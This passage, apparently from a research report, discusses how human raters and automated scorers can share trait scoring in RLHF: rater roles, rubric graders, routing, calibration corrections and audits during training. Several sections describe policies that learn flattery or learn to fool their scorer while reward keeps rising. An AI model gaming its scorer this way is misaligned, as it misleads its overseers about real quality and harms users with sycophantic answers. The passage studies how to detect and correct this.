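The episode is strong evidence against substituting approval for trait scores. Users can give a response a thumbs-up because it flatters them. A rater asked "Does this response praise the idea more than it deserves?" might judge the same response quite differently. The episode is weaker evidence for choosing people over automated scorers, because OpenAI's launch process had no automated sycophancy scorer to compare with the testers' impressions.

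It would also be wrong to conclude that a team should always follow its testers. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, comments that relying on qualitative judgments "feels risky". OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had disliked updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers raise concerns about 80% of faulty updates and 20% of good ones. The chance that an update they object to is faulty is then:

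$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

A 31% chance of a serious fault is a good reason to delay the launch while someone works out what feels wrong and tests for it, even though it doesn't prove that the update is bad. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches because of qualitative signals if necessary, even when A/B tests look good.

Once people had identified sycophancy as a fault, OpenAI could train GPT-5 to avoid it by scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The system card doesn't specify whether people or models assigned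 the training scores. A model could plausibly do this scoring after people have found and defined the fault, so people would be most useful early on, when faults still have to be discovered.

### Whose standard the scores reflect

Facts can't settle some disagreements about traits. People can agree on what a response says and still disagree about whether an assistant should be so blunt, or express a view on a political question at all. Researchers who train a model on scores for such traits have to decide whose judgment to use.

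Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have. They may extend the designers' judgments to cases that the designers have no time to assess. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects. The role determines whom a project should recruit and what it should ask. The questions in this table are illustrations:

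| Role | Suitable raters | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Does this response fit the project's definition of warmth? |
| Provide evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Provide evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most users find this response patronizing? |
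| Exercise authority | A random or representative group | Should an assistant be allowed to answer this way? |

Coyne finds that the reasons earlier research teams gave for using human raters imply different roles for the raters. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about difficult cases, and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when choosing raters. Anthropic's researchers took nearly the opposite approach that year. They wanted to test their training methods without prescribing what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words and didn't select workers for agreement. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking.

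A model can most easily replace raters whose job is to apply the designers' judgment. If it agrees with the designers more often than human raters do, and its remaining mistakes don't create a bias that training can exploit, the designers lose little by using it. On factual questions, the project should use whichever is more accurate. For a medical question, that may well be a model if the alternative is a crowdworker without medical training. When the scores are meant to describe a community's views, a model is only predicting those views.

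Authority is different because it comes from who the raters are. Even an automated scorer that predicted their decisions perfectly wouldn't give them a say. But ordinary raters seldom have this authority either. Coyne argues that they would need to be a random or representative group, and the developers would need to treat their decisions as at least somewhat binding. Rejecting raters who disagree with the designers undermines both conditions. A project that hires twenty easily recruited crowdworkers can't claim that the public chose its model's values, and Coyne warns that such claims can make the developers seem less responsible.

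People can also exercise authority without scoring responses. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles, and a model applies them to responses. This gives the group a say in what the traits should be, which is often where people disagree most about values. The scores still depend on how the model interprets the principles, since two scorers could follow the same principle about respecting users and disagree about whether a blunt correction violates it.

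Public input isn't necessary for every trait. Coyne thinks developers have a good claim to decide matters of style themselves, and that doing so keeps them clearly accountable. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* "the final authority on our vision for Claude", which leaves such decisions with the company. For political controversies, Coyne favours representative input.

He therefore recommends separate rating procedures for different qualities, which trait-based RLHF makes relatively easy. A project could have specialists verify truthfulness, a sample of users rate warmth, and its own researchers judge whether responses fit its definition of corrigibility. Someone still has to set the weights that combine the scores, and Coyne points out that this raises the same question of whose judgment should count.

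Any of these plans can fail if the instructions are vague. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that raters given such an instruction might follow company policy, their own opinions or what they think the community believes, and that this confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree. Replacing raters with a model could hide the problem. The model might apply one interpretation consistently, so its scores would look reliable even though nobody had chosen that interpretation.

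### When the study is small

By the earlier estimates, automation wouldn't pay for itself in a small study that scores 1,000 responses once, which is a simpler reason to keep human raters. If people must still score 200 of those responses to check the automated scorer, automation removes at most 80% of the rating work.

The saving from using people disappears quickly if the project scores repeatedly. If the researchers revise the trait definitions and score all 1,000 responses again, the total rises to 2,000, above the break-even point of about 1,300. It may therefore be best to automate after people have scored the first batch and the researchers have fixed the definitions that caused confusion.

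Rating even 1,000 responses would take one person about 58 hours, and tired raters may become careless or more lenient. If they rate all the baseline's responses before the trained model's, growing leniency will look like an improvement from training. Mixing the two sets in random order, without showing which model wrote which response, spreads the effect across both. Short sessions help limit fatigue, and repeating a few responses lets the project measure rater inconsistency, such as giving the same response a 2 in the morning and a 4 in the afternoon.

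## How can people and models share the scoring?

A project that uses an automated scorer can still have people write the criteria, score the responses the scorer is most likely to get wrong, score a random sample to correct the scorer's average, or check new responses as training goes on. These arrangements catch different mistakes, so a project may benefit from using more than one.

### People write the criteria and a model applies them

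For HealthBench, the medical benchmark used in several of the experiments above, physicians wrote criteria for what a good answer needs. A model does the repetitive work of marking each response against them. This works only if the model applies a criterion roughly as a physician would, so its verdicts need checking against physicians' own.

Two later medical benchmarks report the results of such checks. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians who hadn't helped write the rubrics made 1,296 judgments on 159 responses. The automated grader's kappa with their majority verdict was 0.861. Each physician was also compared with a verdict based on the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements, and the average kappa was 0.810. The grader therefore agreed with the group slightly better than individual physicians did.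 All 159 responses came from one model, so the result may not hold for a policy that writes differently.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a much larger check, with 82,500 decisions from each of two groups of physicians. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.844 against a group made up mostly of residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 0.808 against a more senior group. A grader's validation score therefore depends partly on whose verdicts it is compared with.

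A small project could copy the design of *PanCanBench* (2026), a pancreatic cancer benchmark. Two oncology fellows independently marked 424 criteria on 40 questions, so kappa can be computed between the two fellows and between each fellow and the model. At 30 seconds per criterion, the marking would take each fellow about three and a half hours.

Written criteria also make models more consistent with one another. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two successive models from one family graded the severity of 171 matched test cases without a rubric. They agreed on 66% of the cases, but their kappa was only 0.177. With a written rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662. The pairs of models differ, so the rubric may not account for the whole increase. Models that agree can also both be wrong, and the evidence on their accuracy is limited. One clinician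 checked 12 graded findings and gave the same grade on nine and a grade one step away on the other three.

The weakness named in that paper's title matters for traits because a response can mislead by what it omits. A rubric can catch some omissions by listing what the response should include, such as "tells the user that no such trial exists" in the turmeric conversation. But whoever writes the rubric has to think of each omission first, so someone still has to read actual responses to find the rest.

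### Sending doubtful responses to people

Having people read every response defeats the purpose of automation, so a project can send them only the doubtful ones. A response may be doubtful if the scorer splits its probability between high and low scores. Starting with such cases makes statistical sense. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the information that a comparison adds to a reward model is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.0475 when $p = 0.95$, so the closer comparison adds about five times as much information if the two pairs are otherwise similar.

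Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a fuller routing method for preference labels:

1. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, chooses the better response in every pair.
2. The developers train a reward model on these labels and rank the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each one.
3. Labels near the bottom of the ranking are probably wrong. The method flips the very lowest automatically, and people label the pairs just above them.
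4. The developers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the model's most reliable-looking labels. Then they rank the pairs again and repeat the process.

When people labelled 6% of a chat dataset, accuracy at predicting human preferences on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. When they labelled 7% of a dataset of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. People worked only on a random quarter of each dataset, so they labelled about a quarter of the pairs in that subset. The last reward model then labelled the whole dataset.

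Xu and colleagues also trained policies on the resulting labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's response to that of the starting model, with GPT-4o as the first labeler:

| Labels used for training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on routed pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
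| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Routing did better than assigning the same number of human labels at random, and slightly better than using human labels throughout. Xu and colleagues attribute the second result to their method removing noisy labels. That is plausible, but a model judged the comparison, so it is unclear whether people would see the same advantage.

The accuracy figures also look surprisingly high, since Lee and colleagues' reward model for helpful chat reached only 76.0% with human labels alone. The two sets of test pairs probably differ in difficulty, so a new project shouldn't count on reaching 90%.

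Adding human labels wasn't enough by itself. In one test on the chat data, Xu and colleagues added human labels without repeating them or excluding the model's doubtful labels. After five rounds, accuracy had risen only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A few corrections can have little effect when thousands of other labels remain uncorrected. Lee and colleagues also found no gain from simply mixing human and AI labels.

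Routing can't catch a mistake that the scorer makes confidently and consistently. Suppose GPT-4o prefers the more flattering answer in nearly every pair. The reward model learns to reward flattery, so its scores strongly match those labels and it ranks them near the top, where people check very few. If GPT-4o occasionally picks the honest answer, that label breaks the pattern and falls to the bottom, where the method may flip it to favor the flattering answer.

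Xu and colleagues have people check the top of the ranking, but they check less than 0.1% of the data there. Suppose a project has 10,000 pairs, people label the 1,000 most doubtful, and 500 of the other 9,000 labels are wrong. Checking ten of those 9,000 at random would find no mistakes 56% of the time. Checking 300 would find about 17, which is probably enough to notice that they have something in common.

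Disagreement between automated scorers could also show people which scores to check, but it has the same limitation. The models in Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel seemed to differ from the experts in the same places, so people who checked only the scores on which the models disagreed would find few of the errors.

People may not agree about the routed responses either. In the clinical reasoning benchmark, individual physicians' kappas fell as low as 0.48 on criteria about applying evidence. If a project sends its most contested responses to one person, that person's opinion becomes the label. It is better to have several people score these responses and to keep the spread of their scores.

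### Correcting an average with a calibration set

Routed responses are unusually hard, so the scorer's errors on them don't show how wrong it is on average. Estimating that takes a calibration set, a random sample of responses that both people and the scorer have scored. The project subtracts the scorer's average error on this sample from its average over everything:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{a}_N - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(a_j - h_j\big)$$

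Here $\bar{a}_N$ is the mean automated score for all $N$ responses, and $a_j$ and $h_j$ are the automated and human scores for response $j$ in the calibration set of $m$ responses. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for pass-or-fail labels, the corrected mean is correct on average for any number of responses.

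Suppose a scorer gives 10,000 responses a mean truthfulness score of 0.74. On 200 random responses that people also scored, the human mean is 0.06 lower, so the corrected mean is 0.74 − 0.06 = 0.68. Its precision depends on how much the scores and the differences vary. Let both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the human–model differences one of 0.20. Treating the two samples as independent, the standard error is:

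$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30^2}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.20^2}{200}} \approx 0.014$$

The 200 human scores alone would give a standard error of $0.30/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.021$. Matching the corrected estimate without the automated scorer would take about 430 human scores, so the scorer saves a little over half the human work. This saving is much smaller than one would expect from the difference in price per score.

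More automated scores would hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 human scores. Even with a million automated scores, the standard error would stay at about 0.014. To halve it, the project would need roughly 800 human scores.

The correction can also make an estimate worse. The figures above imply a correlation of about 0.78 between the human and automated scores. If the correlation were 0.4 and the spread of each were unchanged, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.33. The corrected mean would then have a standard error of about 0.023, which is larger than the standard error from the human scores alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of this risk by giving the automated scores less weight when they predict human scores poorly.

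The weight has to be estimated from the data, which is difficult with few human scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that the basic method sometimes does worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few labelled examples. Its software doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 labelled examples. This is a bare minimum, since 15 human scores in the example would give a standard error of 0.05, almost as large as the bias they're meant to measure.

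A calibration set also has to match the unit of the final score. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) had to adapt the method because people judged single documents while the metric covered a whole search query. A project would face a similar problem if its raters marked individual criteria but it reported one trait score per response.

Correcting the average score doesn't correct the individual scores. Suppose the scorer overrates flattering responses by 0.30 and rates all others correctly on average. If a fifth of the responses are flattering, the average bias is 0.06, as in the example. Subtracting 0.06 from every score fixes the mean but leaves flattering responses 0.24 too high and the others 0.06 too low. Flattering responses keep their 0.30 advantage, and the subtraction has no effect on training methods that compare responses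 to the same prompt. The corrected mean is suitable for reporting how truthful a model is, but training on the corrected scores could still teach the model to flatter.

The project team can measure the scorer's error separately for flattering responses. Around 40 of the 200 calibration responses would be flattering, enough to estimate the bias on such responses with a standard error of about 0.025 if the remaining differences have a standard deviation of 0.16. The team could then subtract 0.30 from the scores of flattering responses only. For this to work, someone would first have to suspect that flattery was the problem, and the team would need a reliable way to identify flattering responses.

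### Correcting the training itself

Recent theoretical work applies the correction to the training loss, which avoids having to name each bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs. Let $\ell(\pi; z)$ be the loss of policy $\pi$ on a pair with label $z$. Their loss is:

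$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\pi; \hat{z}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\Big[\ell(\pi; \hat{z}_j) - \ell(\pi; z_j)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on $N$ AI labels $\hat{z}$. The second uses $n$ pairs that also have human labels $z$ to estimate how much the AI labels distort that loss. If the human-labelled pairs come from a different source than the AI-labelled ones, the weight $w_j$ corrects for this by counting a pair more when it is more likely to come from the AI-labelled source. Where people and the AI agree, the bracket is zero. If the AI consistently prefers flattery and people don't, the second term pushes the policy back toward the honest response.

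Xia and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall in true reward, compared with the best possible policy, is at most of the order of:

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat{w}-w\rVert\right)$$

Here $\nu$ is the rate at which human and AI labels disagree, $v$ measures how complex the available policies are, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the last term is the error in estimating the weights. More AI labels shrink only the first term. Human labels shrink the second, and fewer are needed when the scorer agrees with people more often. For example, 1,000 human labels at 10% disagreement reduce it as much as 4,000 at 40%.

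The guarantee assumes that human labels are accurate, independent of one another and consistent with the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the best policy is one the training could represent. The responses that matter must not be too rare in the data, because $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on their probability and the bound grows to infinity as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. The disagreement rate must also hold for each prompt and pair, as well as for the data overall. A scorer that is almost always wrong about flattery fits this assumption poorly, even if flattery is uncommon.

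In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in existing datasets at random and then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. Random errors are noise, which is easier to deal with than bias. A further experiment on chat is more relevant. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the AI labels, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, stood in for people. They agreed on 62% of pairs. The table gives each policy's win rate against reference responses in chat, at the more random of two sampling settings:

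| Training labels | Random errors | A weak model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.5% | 50.7% |
| Mixed, without correction | 59.0% | 74.5% |
| Mixed, with correction | 68.7% | 79.8% |
| All from the reliable source | 68.5% | 84.5% |

The correction recovered the whole loss from using mixed labels when the errors were random, but only about half when they came from a real model. The two cases used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the main results are too optimistic for a project whose scorer has consistent biases. No people judged the policies in either case.

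An unbiased correction also can't avoid the limit that appeared in the calibration example. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that, except when AI and human labels are perfectly related, its variance can't fall below a floor set by the number of human labels. They propose correcting only part of the bias when human labels are scarce. With unlimited AI labels, the best share to correct is:

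$$a^{*} = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here $B$ is the size of the bias and $S$ is the variation in human labels that the AI labels can't predict. The formula is for training updates, but the numbers from the calibration example can illustrate it. With 200 human scores, $S/n$ is about 0.00018. For a bias of 0.06, the best share to correct is 95%. For a bias of 0.01, it is 36%, because a full correction would add more error than it removed.

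The bias is hard to estimate precisely. The 200 human scores give an estimate with a standard error of 0.014, which is too large to reliably distinguish a bias of 0.01 from one of 0.03. Frankel and colleagues estimate the best share as training proceeds and report better results than earlier correction methods on models of up to 3 billion parameters. But their formula treats bias as an error of a given size at each step. A policy can learn to exploit whatever bias remains, so an error that was worth accepting at first may grow.

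Two other theoretical results support keeping some human labels and keeping them separate from model scores. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that an algorithm can lose more reward than necessary if it treats all feedback as coming from an ideal source. A project should therefore record who or what supplied every score. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) considers a choice between true labels and cheaper preferences over AI outputs. When the true labels contain information that the preferences lack, the unreliability of the estimates grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero.

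### Checking fresh responses throughout training

All these corrections rely on human scores for responses like the ones the policy is now writing. Xia and colleagues' second method updates its correction as the policy changes, but only by reweighting old human labels. In the earlier example of stored scores, empty apologies grew from one response in a thousand to 30% of the policy's output. A calibration set of 200 early responses would probably contain no empty apologies, in which case reweighting its labels could not correct the scores those apologies receive.

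For pass-or-fail scores, one alternative to subtracting the average error is to measure two rates on the calibration set: the share $t$ of good responses that the scorer passes and the share $f$ of bad ones. If it passes a share $p$ of all responses, the true share of good ones is:

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

This remains correct when the policy improves, as long as $t$ and $f$ stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports that its correction still holds when the data shift between calibration and test, under an assumption about the judge that the paper calls mild. Reinforcement learning makes such assumptions much less safe because it reinforces bad responses that the scorer passes, which raises $f$.

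Suppose an early policy is truthful in half of its responses, and the scorer passes 95% of truthful responses and 20% of untruthful ones. The table compares two later policies, one that became more truthful and one that only learned to fool the scorer:

| Policy | Truly truthful | Untruthful responses passed | Scorer's pass rate | After subtracting the early error | Using the early error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
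| Early | 50% | 20% | 57.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Later, improved | 80% | 20% | 80% | 72.5% | 80% |
| Later, fools the scorer | 50% | 60% | 77.5% | 70% | 77% |

For the last policy, both corrections give an estimated gain of at least 20 points, although there was no real gain. This error can't be detected from the automated scores alone, so people have to look at new responses.

At regular intervals, people audit the scorer by scoring a fresh random sample from the current policy without seeing the automated scores. The project then compares the scorer's average error on each trait with that from the previous audit. With the figures from the calibration example, two audits of 200 responses would measure a change in bias with a standard error of 0.02. If the scorer's mean score rose from 0.74 to 0.84 while its average error grew from 0.06 to 0.15, subtracting the old error would give the new policy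 0.78, an apparent gain of 0.10. Subtracting the new error would give it 0.69, barely distinguishable from the original 0.68.

Scoring 200 responses on three traits would take one person about five hours, at 30 seconds per score. At the Prolific rate from the earlier estimates, that is about $80 per audit, or $800 for ten. An audit of 50 responses would cost a quarter as much, but its standard error would be 0.04, so it could easily miss a change of 0.06.

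Companies already use human checks on automated evaluation. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the retailer Lowe's that has scored more than 2 million chatbot records. Four annotators, who didn't know which model had done the scoring, labelled 12,980 of them, about 0.6%. The main agreement figures cover classifying requests and judging translations, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the pipeline's truthfulness scores. Each record had only one human label, so it is impossible to tell a scorer's mistake from an annotator's.

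That pipeline evaluates a chatbot rather than training one. Published tests of human audits within a training run are hard to find. The closest evidence is from Mahmoud and colleagues, who used stronger models to check a policy regularly and found that its real gains had stopped while its reward was still rising. People could do these checks instead, but how often they would need to do them is still a matter of judgment.

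Between audits, a project can make the reward more conservative. Liu and colleagues describe methods that average several reward models or subtract a penalty when the reward estimate is uncertain. These methods discourage the policy from producing responses that the reward models can't score reliably. Like routing, they can't help when the models make the same error with high confidence.

Audits can miss rare faults too. A random sample of 200 responses has a 13% chance of containing no example of a fault that affects 1% of responses, and an 82% chance if the fault affects 0.1%. People could search directly for rare but serious faults, or read responses with unusually high rewards, as long as they keep those scores out of the random sample.

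When an audit finds a growing error, the project can return to an earlier version of the policy, revise the criterion and rescore the responses. The audited responses are useful examples for that revision, but they can't show whether the revision worked, because the new criterion was written to fit them. The next check needs responses that nobody has used yet.
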